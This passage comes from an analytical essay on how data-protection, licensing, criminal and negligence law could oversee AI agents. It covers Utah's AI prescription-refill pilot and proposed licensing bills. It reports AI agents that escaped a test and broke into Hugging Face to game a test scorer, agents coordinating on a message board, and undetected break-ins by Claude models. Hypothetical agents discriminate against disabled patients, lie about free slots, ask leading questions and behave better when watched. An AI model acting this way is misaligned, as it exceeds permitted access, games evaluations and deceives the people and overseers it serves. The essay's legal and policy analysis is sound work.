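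But the attacked company has the duty to report. If the attack on Hugging Face exposed personal data covered by the GDPR, Hugging Face had to report it and then answer questions about its own security. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible, so the authority would have learned nothing from its first report about OpenAI's test or the agents' message board. OpenAI had no duty to report what its agents had done to another company, though it would have had to report if they had also exposed personal data on its own servers.

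The Commission has proposed that controllers report only breaches posing a high risk, and that they do so within 96 hours, according to Mondaq. This would spare companies and authorities a lot of paperwork about misdirected emails. But regulators could miss a minor breach that is the first sign of an AI agent getting out of control.

Rights law gives an authority little reason to ask about misbehaviour that affects nobody. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents were already leaving one another notes and using the internet without permission. As far as anyone knows, they had not yet touched another person's data or property, so no right-holder could have complained.

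### Updates and sequences of decisions

An assessment made before first use describes the system as it was then. Article 27 requires the deployer to update the information only if it "considers" that something has changed, so the duty does not arise if the deployer notices no change. The deployer must notify the authority of the original results, but the article does not expressly require it to send updates. The GDPR's duty to review an assessment when the risk changes is a little stricter. Both duties, like the product rules, are hard to apply to gradual drift.

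Fundamental rights still apply after an AI system is released, so someone who suffers discrimination two years later can complain even if the original assessment was perfect. But the complaint comes after the harm, so it cannot replace an assessment that would have prevented it.

Rights law is better suited to multi-step harm because a judge can consider the combined effect of a series of acts on one person. In *Dougoz v. Greece* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found that the cumulative effect of a man's detention conditions over many months, including severe overcrowding and nowhere to sleep, amounted to degrading treatment. Similarly, a person affected by a long series of an agent's actions would not have to find the one faulty step. The SCHUFA ruling helps when the steps involve several companies, because a credit agency and a lender can no longer each say that the other made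 the decision.

Establishing who is responsible may still be difficult. In CERRE's example of the four hospital systems, the patient could show what happened to them but not necessarily which organisation failed in its duty.

### Harm to society

Even a generous system of individual rights may miss some of the harm that AI does. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes collective harm from societal harm. Collective harm is the sum of harms to a group's members, such as all the people of colour who face discrimination from a biased facial recognition system. Enough individual claims could in principle cover it. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares, such as living in a country that treats its citizens equally, and it also affects people whose faces the system never scanned.

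Smuha gives three reasons why individual claims are a poor defence against societal harm. People may not know that an opaque system has harmed them, or be able to prove it (the "knowledge gap problem"). Their share of the harm may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit (the "threshold problem"). They may also have consented because they benefited, even though others bear the consequences (the "egocentrism problem"). For instance, a company can use data one person gave freely to target someone who gave none.

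The GDPR has eased the threshold problem by letting non-profit organisations bring complaints on people's behalf. The knowledge gap is harder to close, and representation does little to protect an interest that belongs to nobody in particular. Smuha draws remedies from environmental law: impact assessments open to public comment, independent public monitoring, and procedural rights for people who cannot show personal harm. *Collective Societal Risks*, from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), likewise argues that EU rules overlook the cumulative effects of individually lawful AI systems.

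The European Court of Human Rights has developed a partial answer through positive duties, which require states to protect people as well as leave them alone. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. The court held that the right to life obliges states to regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing and supervision, and to inform the public. This duty applies even if the authorities do not know in advance who the victims will be.

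In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued before the European Court of Human Rights that their government was doing too little about climate change, which exposes them to dangerous heat. The court rejected the complaints of four individual women because climate change had not affected them intensely enough, but it accepted the association's complaint without requiring its members to meet that standard. It ruled that Switzerland had breached the right to private and family life, partly by failing to set a carbon budget or an equivalent limit on emissions. It did not rule on the right to life, though it drew on similar principles from cases about that right.

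This ruling answers part of Smuha's objection by adopting something close to a remedy Smuha proposed. It is doubtful how far the ruling applies to AI, because the court tied the special rule for associations to the nature of climate change and could rely on broad scientific agreement and on targets that Switzerland had accepted. There is no equivalent of a carbon budget for losing control of an AI system, and experts disagree more about that danger than about climate change. *Öneryıldız* is probably the better precedent for AI that could kill people, if the authorities know, or ought to know, how dangerous the activity is.

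Both cases also concern what a state owes its people. A court can find, usually years later, that a government's rules are inadequate. Such a ruling may lead to better legislation, but it does not give a regulator a report about a particular company's agents or the power to stop them.

### What the clinic's patients would need to know

The hypothetical clinic's refusals are a familiar kind of case, known as indirect discrimination. An apparently neutral practice, such as offering slots to patients who are likely to attend, puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The clinic must show that it had a legitimate aim and that its method was appropriate and necessary.

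Whether the agent's method achieves the clinic's aim depends on how a court describes that aim. The method lowers the rate of missed appointments, but the clinic now sees fewer patients, so the method fails if the aim was to see more. With either aim, necessity would be hard to show, because the clinic could have phoned patients the day before, arranged transport or offered video appointments without excluding anyone.

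The EU's directive on disability discrimination covers employment but not healthcare, so this claim would depend mainly on national law. The GDPR applies across the EU and may give the patients a second claim. EU data protection authorities consider that a decision affecting access to health services can be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. A single refusal probably isn't significant enough, but months of refusals could be. Since the agent decides alone and uses health data, the clinic would normally need the patients' explicit consent or legislation that permits such decisions in the public interest. If the processing was risky enough to require an impact assessment, the clinic should also have reviewed that assessment when the update gave the agent access to medical records.

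Unlike a breach of purely national discrimination law, a breach of the GDPR could also count towards a serious incident under the AI Act, because the GDPR is EU law that protects fundamental rights. Article 77 would help less, because although an equality body could ask for the documents that the supplier keeps under the AI Act, the supplier of a scheduler that is not high-risk may have almost none.

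All this depends on somebody complaining. A patient would have to know that there were free slots when the agent said there were none, that it had used their medical record, and that it was giving other disabled patients the same answer. Under the Act's general disclosure rule, patients learn only that they are dealing with an AI system. They can use a GDPR request to find out what data the clinic holds about them and, for automated decisions covered by Article 22, to get a meaningful explanation of the logic. But they cannot obtain other patients' records, which they would need to detect the pattern.

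Under EU discrimination law, claimants must first present facts that suggest discrimination before the other side has to disprove it. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer did not have to tell a rejected job applicant whether it had hired someone else, though a national court could take the employer's refusal into account. A patient who asks the clinic who got the Tuesday slot could be in much the same position. A data protection authority, however, can order the clinic to hand over the information it needs for an investigation. It can also investigate without a complaint, but it would need some reason to pick this clinic, whose published figures show only that fewer patients are missing their appointments.

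## Professional licensing of AI systems

Licensing law controls who may do certain kinds of work. In the late nineteenth century, American patients had to choose among dubious remedies and doctors whose training varied widely. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) writes that the Flexner Report of 1910 exposed how much medical schools varied in quality, and that common national standards followed. Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, sees a similar lack of standards in clinical AI today.

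An American doctor must earn a degree from an accredited school, pass a three-step national exam, and complete a period of supervised work before practising independently. A licensed doctor owes patients duties such as confidentiality and informed consent, usually has to take continuing education, and can lose the licence for misconduct. Physician assistants have a narrower scope of practice and typically work with a physician. Hospitals also decide which procedures each practitioner may perform there.

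A licensing board can act before anyone is injured. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards' policy *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), inadequate medical records were the basis for 6% of disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019. A board can also discipline practitioners by supervising them more closely instead of expelling them. Minutes from the State of Utah describe the medical board hearing a compliance report, then questioning a practitioner on probation with a supervisor present.

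### Who would hold the licence

Boards currently license the professional who uses an AI system, though they could license the system itself or the company that operates it. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) holds that medical boards regulate physicians, not their tools, and that a physician is accountable for harm from using AI. A physician who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why, even if the patient recovers. If the algorithm is too complex to follow step by step, the physician should still offer a reasonable interpretation of its output.

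Relying on the doctor's license gives the board a person to question, but it assumes that a doctor considers each recommendation, which is no longer true when a system handles cases alone. Licensing the system lets the regulator examine it directly. Licensing the company gives the regulator an entity with money, records and a legal address, but a well-run company can still release a model that behaves badly.

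### Proposals to license clinical AI

Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose licensing AI systems. They argue that medical device rules suit software with one narrow task, but a general-purpose model can interpret a lab result, suggest a dose and counsel the patient. One company may also have built the model, a second fine-tuned it and a third added plug-ins.

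Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reproduces a comparison with human licensing in which an AI system would first take "national board examinations" in defined competences, then complete a "residency" in accredited health centres. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of these functions to allow and could switch the system off locally if its results fell below a set threshold.

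Every year the system would retake updated tests, and the board would review its clinical results. The board could put the system on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke its licence, and would list disciplined models in a public database. Liability would depend on the system's autonomy. The supervising clinician and hospital would be liable for higher-risk functions, and the developer for lower-risk functions that the system performs more independently.

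Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel endorsed this approach in JAMA in April 2026 and added a pass mark. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI model would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exam. About half of human candidates score below the median on any one step, so this is stricter than the standard for people. But it may be easy for a model to meet. Bressman considers board-style exams "no longer a meaningful benchmark", because models that excel at them may still invent facts or tell patients what they want to hear.

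The supervised period therefore has to reveal most of what matters. Bergman's example is a model in a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. Clinicians would review the model's cases until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. The resulting licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps in that clinic, but not prescribe without a clinician.

The Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, wants to license the company instead. It published its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) in January and a revised version, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), in August. A nearly identical draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, was submitted to ALEC, a network of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses. It becomes ALEC's official policy only if the legislators on ALEC's board approve it.

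| | 2025 proposal | 2026 JAMA framework | Cicero model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Licence holder** | The AI system | The AI system, in a particular setting | The company |
| **Entry standard** | Tests of defined competences | At least the human median on medical exams | Benchmarks matching a reasonably prudent human provider |
| **Supervised start** | Pilot in accredited centres | Clinicians review a set number of cases | Provisional licence, normally for two years |
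| **Later checks** | Annual retest and clinical results | Renewal every one or two years, with monitoring | Annual performance report |
| **Authority** | Ideally a new federal board, with roles for the FDA and state boards | A new federal office | The state's licensing division |

The Cicero bill has four levels of autonomy. The lowest offers voluntary licences to systems that don't need one, and the highest allows full independence. The bill presumes that AI services are lawful unless data show a specific safety risk. If the state misses its deadline for deciding on an application, the company automatically receives a provisional licence for up to 90 days, as long as it swears that it meets the minimum requirements.

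During the provisional period, the state may limit a company to certain areas or a maximum number of patients. These limits do not apply to consenting patients who have a physician's referral and live in an area short of health professionals, or who have several chronic conditions. In a state with widespread shortages, this exception could cover a large share of patients. The state could still require physicians to review cases.

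The Cicero Institute defends these provisions by arguing that people will use medical AI whatever legislators do, and that long waits for a doctor also harm patients. This is a fair argument against indefinite delay, but it gives weaker support for issuing a licence because an office was slow to act.

Illinois made the opposite choice in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act reserves therapy for licensed humans, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and for tasks such as keeping notes, which in some cases requires the client's consent. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The state does not have to work out how to examine an AI therapist, but it also receives no data on how one performs. How much the ban covers depends on what counts as therapy,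 since a company can offer lonely people a "companion" to talk to without calling it treatment.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has let an AI system do a small part of a doctor's job without giving anyone a new licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic, a health technology company, to use its software to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, 191 drugs are eligible. Controlled substances are excluded.

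A patient proves their identity, photographs the prescription label and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The software then approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards, and from then on doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample, so the plan may have changed. The agreement allows changes if the state approves them in writing.

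Utah has promised not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice or discipline the doctor whose name appears on a prescription renewal, if the doctor did nothing else and did not deal directly with the patient or another provider. After a bad renewal, the licensing authority could therefore have no licence to revoke, because the software has none and the named doctor is protected. The state can still end the agreement at any time, and injured patients can still sue. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

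In May, Utah published results for the first five months. Per 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 698 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI referred the case to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor considered the referral too cautious | 87 |

Doctors reportedly agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or 97% after a second review. The second review could only raise the figure, because the second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had asked for more information. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review.

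About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits so far. Even if none of the first 250 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of patients to get a 95% confidence limit. Yesil (2026) adds in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that agreement with doctors measures whether the software follows protocol, not whether patients avoid harm from their drugs over time.

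The pilot was still in its first phase after about seven months. Meanwhile, Utah has admitted other companies, including one that Yesil says is moving into first-time prescriptions for acne.

### Can supervision reveal bad means?

Licensing exams reveal little about whether a system will pursue its goal by forbidden means, because they test competence, and finding such means takes competence. An agent might also try to cheat on the exam, just as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test.

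Supervised practice is more useful if the supervisor sees how the system works as well as what it decides. Suppose a renewal agent learns to ask leading questions, such as "You haven't had any side effects, have you?", because it completes more renewals that way. The patient says no, the record shows no side effects, and the reviewing doctor approves the renewal. Utah's reviewers judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. Under the agreement, they are also supposed to assess how accurately it takes a patient's history, but they would have to read the conversation, not just its result, to notice the leading questions.

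Random checks make detection slower. If the agent handled 10,000 renewals a month and led 10 patients to pass over a side effect, a 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^10). Over three months the chance would rise to nearly 80%, but the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem. An agent might also behave better when it expects a review. A trainee doctor might do the same, but colleagues and nurses see the trainee for years, including outside assessments.

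As models improve, doctors may also resist supervising them. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that Emanuel thinks human involvement may worsen results once AI is more accurate than clinicians. This objection applies more strongly to letting a doctor overrule each decision than to having one review decisions afterwards, because later review doesn't change the treatment.

Rules on professional conduct have an advantage over the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires one of the listed harms, because they can apply when no harm results. A doctor who falsifies a record can face discipline even if the patient gets better. The Cicero bill similarly requires companies to report "a material near miss". It also imposes a duty to act solely in the patient's best clinical interest, and lists software "configured to prioritize" the company's finances as a violation. A company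 could argue that its system learned to do this without anyone configuring it to, but the general duty would probably still apply.

### One licence for many versions and copies

A licensing board can assume that most of what it knew about a doctor last year still holds, because the doctor is the same person despite having learned and forgotten things. That assumption may not hold for an AI product, because the company can replace the model overnight and keep the product's name.

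The Utah pilot already raises this problem. After doctors judged 31% of the software's referrals overly cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The tuned version would approve some requests that the current one refers to a doctor, and it might make mistakes that the first reviews could not have found. Under the agreement, Doctronic is expected to update the software regularly, but it does not appear to have to repeat the first phase after an update.

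Annual exams leave a similar gap. A company that updates its system monthly could release eleven versions between two exams. Requiring a new licence for each version would close the gap, but a company would then have to wait for a licence before repairing a dangerous fault. It would be better for the regulator to approve some changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, and to require a new supervised period when the system gains a new function or more autonomy.

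The Cicero bill requires companies to keep a snapshot of every version for two years so that the state can replay a decision. It exempts components that the company cannot access, citing general-purpose language models as an example. In many products, such a model would do most of the reasoning. If its developer changed it, the company might be unable to reproduce a past decision, even with a complete record of its own instructions.

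An AI system running as many copies can make far more errors than one doctor, even at the same error rate. Suppose both make a serious error once in 10,000 consultations. A doctor with 2,500 consultations a year would make one such error every four years on average, while a system with a million consultations would make 100 a year. The system's errors are easier to detect as a pattern, and one patch may correct every copy, while retraining hundreds of doctors would take much longer.

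But revoking the system's licence would also remove every copy at once. Patients in rural areas might lose their only provider, so a regulator might hesitate to revoke it. The Cicero bill requires each company to have a closure plan that transfers patient data to a successor within 72 hours. This protects the records, but patients would still need another provider. The local suspensions that Bressman and colleagues propose would be easier to use, because a hospital could switch off a system that works badly there without affecting the rest of the country.

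Revoking one company's licence could also leave a faulty model in use, because another company that builds on the same model can carry on. A public database of disciplined systems would help if it identified the underlying model.

### Judging a whole course of care

A board investigating a doctor can read months of records and ask whether the treatment as a whole was acceptable. This suits harm that develops over several steps better than a product test that checks outputs one by one. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned in April that patients who keep refilling a prescription without reassessment may spend months or years on outdated treatment. Each 90-day renewal can look reasonable, even though four in a row add up to a year without reassessment. Utah's agreement addresses this by limiting the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician, in person or remotely.

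Boards are less well placed to notice a pattern across many patients, since an investigation often starts with a complaint about one. The Cicero bill addresses one kind of pattern by allowing the state to compare how often a company recommends its own affiliates, such as a pharmacy, with the regional average. If the company's rate is significantly higher, the law presumes unlawful steering and the company must show otherwise. The state doesn't need a complaint or evidence that any particular recommendation was bad. These audits cover only referrals and prescriptions, but regulators could use the same method to look for other patterns.

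Conduct review is also harder when several agents share the work. Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams often left safety problems to someone else, and that putting one agent in charge of safety helped. Hospitals similarly make one physician responsible for a patient. The Cicero bill requires companies whose systems are more autonomous to appoint a medical director to oversee safety, but the position does not by itself make the director liable for what the AI does. If four companies each hold a licence for one system in a chain, each director may oversee only that company's system.

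### Objections to licensing AI

A doctor who loses a licence loses a career that took many years to build. Software has no career to lose, but revoking its licence still protects patients by stopping it from practising, whether or not the threat deters anyone. The company will also want to avoid losing income, which is a good reason to make it answerable alongside the system, though it might start again under another name. The Cicero bill requires criminal background checks on anyone who owns 10% or more of an applicant, but these might not reveal an earlier revocation, because losing a licence is not a crime.

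In their editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the 2025 proposal a "clever thought experiment" and say it would be difficult in practice to define who is responsible and to find regulators with enough expertise. More money could help with expertise, but it would not settle whether the model's developer, the company selling the service or the hospital should answer for a mistake.

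Existing professionals may also use licensing to keep competitors out. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), dentists on a state board had tried to stop non-dentists from offering cheaper teeth whitening. The US Supreme Court held that such a board is not exempt from competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

The Cicero bill tries to prevent this by requiring six votes on a nine-member board for any rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do. Only four members would be practising clinicians, and four others would be experts in fields such as health technology and AI. Those four experts could together block a restriction that every clinician supported, so the six-vote requirement reduces one risk of capture but creates another.

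Utah's experience suggests that doctors may also have too little influence. The medical board learned of the pilot only after its launch and asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The department had consulted medical professionals before the launch, but ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the five people overseeing the programme are AI specialists and none is a doctor. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

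The most serious limitation is that most of what agents do belongs to no licensed profession. People generally need no licence to write software, order supplies or answer customers' emails. No professional board would have had a reason to supervise the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Legislators could instead require a licence for a dangerous activity, as they do for handling explosives, but they would have to define the activity in advance. A general-purpose agent that gives medical, legal and tax advice might also fall under three different boards.

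### Why the clinic's scheduler needs no licence

The hypothetical clinic's agent works in healthcare and makes its own decisions, but it does not practise medicine. The FSMB describes patient scheduling as a "purely administrative" task. The Illinois law also allows AI to manage appointments and reminders for a therapist as administrative work. A human receptionist who turned the same patients away would not need a medical licence either.

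The Cicero bill also excludes software whose only function is scheduling, unless it materially influences a clinical function for a particular patient. The bill defines such influence as a reasonable likelihood that someone will rely on the software to make, change or forgo a clinical decision. The disabled patients could argue that refusing them appointments means forgoing every clinical decision a doctor would have made about them. They could also argue that choosing who gets seen is a form of triage, which the bill counts as clinical.

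The company would reply that its agent uses medical records to predict attendance, not illness, and that no clinician relies on it for advice about treatment. This is probably the more natural reading. Even on the patients' reading, a regulator would first have to discover that a product sold as a calendar was selecting patients. The update that gave the agent access to medical records might not alert anyone, because an unlicensed company has no duty to tell a licensing board when it changes its product.

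The clinic's doctors do have licences, and a board might discipline them for abandoning or discriminating against patients if it could show that they knew or should have known about the refusals. But the doctors would have little reason to suspect anything. A board usually reconstructs what happened from the patient's medical record, and there would be no consultation to review if the agent never offered an appointment.

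## Liability based on intent, fault and nuisance

A court learns of a risk when someone brings a case, usually a person or company that has suffered a loss, and sometimes the state. It has no inspectors and receives no incident reports, but it can compel evidence once a case begins. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. An attorney general can often demand evidence before suing. California announced a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face in August 2026 and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for information, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state sued on 16 November.

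But a victim has to notice the harm before it can sue. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in *AI Gone Rogue* that two of the three organisations Anthropic first identified as victims of break-ins by its Claude models had not detected the activity. Hugging Face did know about the intrusion it suffered, but by late September it had not taken OpenAI to court.

Courts look for different things depending on the kind of liability. For most serious crimes, the prosecutor must prove a mental element, meaning intent, knowledge or recklessness. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Public nuisance covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air or an open road.

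### Intent when no human ordered the intrusion

The main computer crime statutes are the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 and the UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990. Both separate what a person did from what they had in mind. The agents typed the commands that opened Hugging Face's servers. If an OpenAI employee had typed them, most of the offences below would be easy to consider.

| Offence | What the person must do | Required state of mind | Difficulty in the Hugging Face case |
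|---|---|---|---|
| **CFAA (a)(2)** | Access a computer without authorisation and obtain information | Intent to access it | No employee is known to have wanted access to Hugging Face |
| **CFAA (a)(4)** | Gain something of value through unauthorised access | Knowledge, and intent to defraud | The agents wanted to fool a test scorer; no employee did |
| **CFAA (a)(5)(A)** | Send code or commands that damage a computer | Knowledge of sending them, and intent to cause damage | Staff started the agents but did not choose the commands |
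| **CFAA (a)(5)(B)** | Access a computer without authorisation and damage it | Intent to access it, and recklessness about the damage | Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access |
| **UK Act, section 1** | Make a computer perform a function | Intent to gain access, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised | Staff intended access only to test targets, which they had authorised |
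| **UK Act, section 3** | Do an unauthorised act to a computer, or cause one | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about impairing a computer | Staff may not have known that the act was taking place |

Section 1 of the UK Act does not require the intent to be directed at any particular computer. This would help a prosecutor if a company had released its agents to attack whatever they could find, but it helps less when the company chose targets it owned and tried to isolate them.

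Section 3 looks more promising because it also covers causing an act. HSF Kramer accepts that this wording may cover someone who acts through an autonomous agent, but a prosecutor would still have to identify something that person did with the required knowledge. The firm reads recklessness in section 3 as concerning the harm that an intentional act might do, so it would not seem to cover an operator who did not know that any act against an outside computer would take place.

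An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can prosecute it, even though some of the agents wrote that the attack was unauthorised, which might suggest intent. Cohen and colleagues add that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

### The recklessness argument

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, nevertheless see a plausible case under the CFAA's recklessness provision, (a)(5)(B). Recklessness roughly means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good reason. A company that tells a very capable model to exploit software, disables its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside might well meet that description.

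The facts suggest that OpenAI may have been reckless about whether its agents would get out, but the statute requires intentional access to the computer and accepts recklessness only about the damage that follows. Another version of the offence, (a)(5)(C), requires no particular state of mind about the damage, but the access must still be intentional.

The lawyers' main precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next across the early internet. Morris wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention, so it checked whether a computer already had a copy. Administrators could have defeated the worm by making their computers falsely report that they had one, so Morris had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and computers at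 universities and military sites crashed or slowed to a halt. Morris argued that he had not intended any damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the statute as it then stood required him to have intended the unauthorized access but not the damage.

*Morris* resembles a case about AI agents in that a person started a program, it ran without further instructions, and he was guilty even though the result was not the one he wanted. But Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a test. The ruling therefore helps a prosecutor with the damage but not with proving that the access was intentional. The court could also infer Morris's purpose from the code, because he had written the instructions that the worm followed. OpenAI's agents picked their own target and worked out how to reach it. A closer analogy would be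 a researcher who keeps a worm in a laboratory to study it and forgets to unplug a cable, and the court in *Morris* did not hold that such a person is a hacker.

*Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), which Cohen and colleagues also cite, has the same limitation. An American court allowed a CFAA claim to proceed after a remote software update from Porsche allegedly damaged a customer's car. Porsche meant to send the update, though not to damage the car.

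In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally. This may lead to more investigations, but an executive order cannot change the elements of an offence.

The victim of a CFAA violation can also sue for compensation. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, but the victim must still show that someone violated the Act, including the mental element. The provision that allows these suits also bars claims for negligent software design. A company whose only fault was a badly built test would therefore have a good argument that Congress meant such claims to be brought under other law.

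### When the operator knows

Intent is much easier to prove if a person knows what an agent is doing and lets it continue. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that logs into customers' Amazon accounts and shops for them. Amazon had sent Perplexity a formal demand to stop, and because the people who ran the agent had read it, nobody had to establish the agent's own intent. Mondaq reports that in March 2026 a federal judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the CFAA by continuing, and ordered it to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. An appeals court suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

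The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack also alleges knowledge. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to do so. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the claim in its title. The published record supports part of the claim, because OpenAI staff had seen some of the agents' rule-breaking before the attack. But knowing that agents are breaking a test's rules is different from knowing that they are inside another company's servers. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

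LASST also relies on a California statute, in force since January 2026, under which a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to LASST, lawmakers passed it after warnings that AI could act outside human control (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The statute does not remove the need to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI may still present evidence about causation and about what it could have foreseen.

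The mental element therefore gives a company some benefit from not knowing what its agents do. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to remove a safeguard, including the risks, the containment measures and who approved it, because a documented analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. These records would help an investigator, but they could also show that employees predicted an escape and went ahead, so a company worried about liability has a reason to keep them vague.

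### What the company should have foreseen

Negligence depends on what the company should have foreseen, rather than on what the agent wanted. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, that it fell short of reasonable care, that this caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. HSF Kramer expects such claims to be conceptually easier than prosecutions because, without attributing a state of mind to anyone, a court can examine how a company designed a test and which safeguards it had.

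American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (p) times the size of the loss (L), or B < p × L. Here p × L is again the simple formula for risk.

Suppose that properly isolating a test costs $2 million and that an escape would cause a loss of $50 million. If a sensible developer would put the chance of an escape at 1%, the expected loss is $500,000 and the developer may reasonably skip the precaution. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $5 million and skipping it is careless. The two amounts are equal at 4% (2 ÷ 50). No judge will have figures this exact, but the example shows why published incidents matter. Before July 2026, a developer could have argued for a figure near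 1%, but that is much harder now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described agents that broke out of their tests.

A court should judge the July attack by what OpenAI knew or ought to have known in July. That can include what OpenAI's own staff discovered in May and June, but it cannot include what Anthropic disclosed later. All of these findings count when a court judges the next company.

The company also does not need to foresee exactly how the harm will happen. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. Burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them, and that was enough for liability even though nobody expected an explosion. Likewise, a developer that should have foreseen agents escaping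 and breaking into something could be liable even if it did not predict a message board, stolen credentials and an attack on one particular website.

This makes negligence better suited to agents than most of the law considered so far. A careful company plans for goal-directed misbehaviour as it does for other hazards. The standard of care applies on the day of the accident, so a company cannot rely on a test from before an update if it should have known that the update changed the agent. In a multi-step case with a single operator, the claimant can challenge the whole arrangement without identifying which agent went wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues' findings on teams would help show that the danger was foreseeable. If several companies are involved, however, the claimant must still show whose carelessness caused the harm.

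Negligence law leaves the agents' behaviour largely unexplained. A judge needs to know whether the developer isolated the agents adequately, but may never need to know why hundreds of them attacked a company rather than fail a test. If the developer took every reasonable precaution and the agents found a flaw that nobody could have expected, the developer isn't liable, even though the model is just as dangerous as before.

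Liability is also limited to certain kinds of harm. A near miss supports no claim for damages, and courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by local businesses that had lost customers during a months-long gas leak but had suffered no injury or property damage. A company that loses a week's sales because an AI agent has disabled someone else's server might also be denied compensation.

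Using published incidents as evidence in later cases also gives developers a reason not to publish them. A developer that describes its failures candidly helps people later harmed by other companies prove their claims, and may also help people it harms itself. Mandatory reporting reduces this problem, but many incidents don't have to be reported.

### California's case against OpenAI

In its lawsuit, California claims that OpenAI violated state consumer protection law and created a public nuisance (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The consumer protection claim rests on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit does not rely mainly on computer crime law or negligence.

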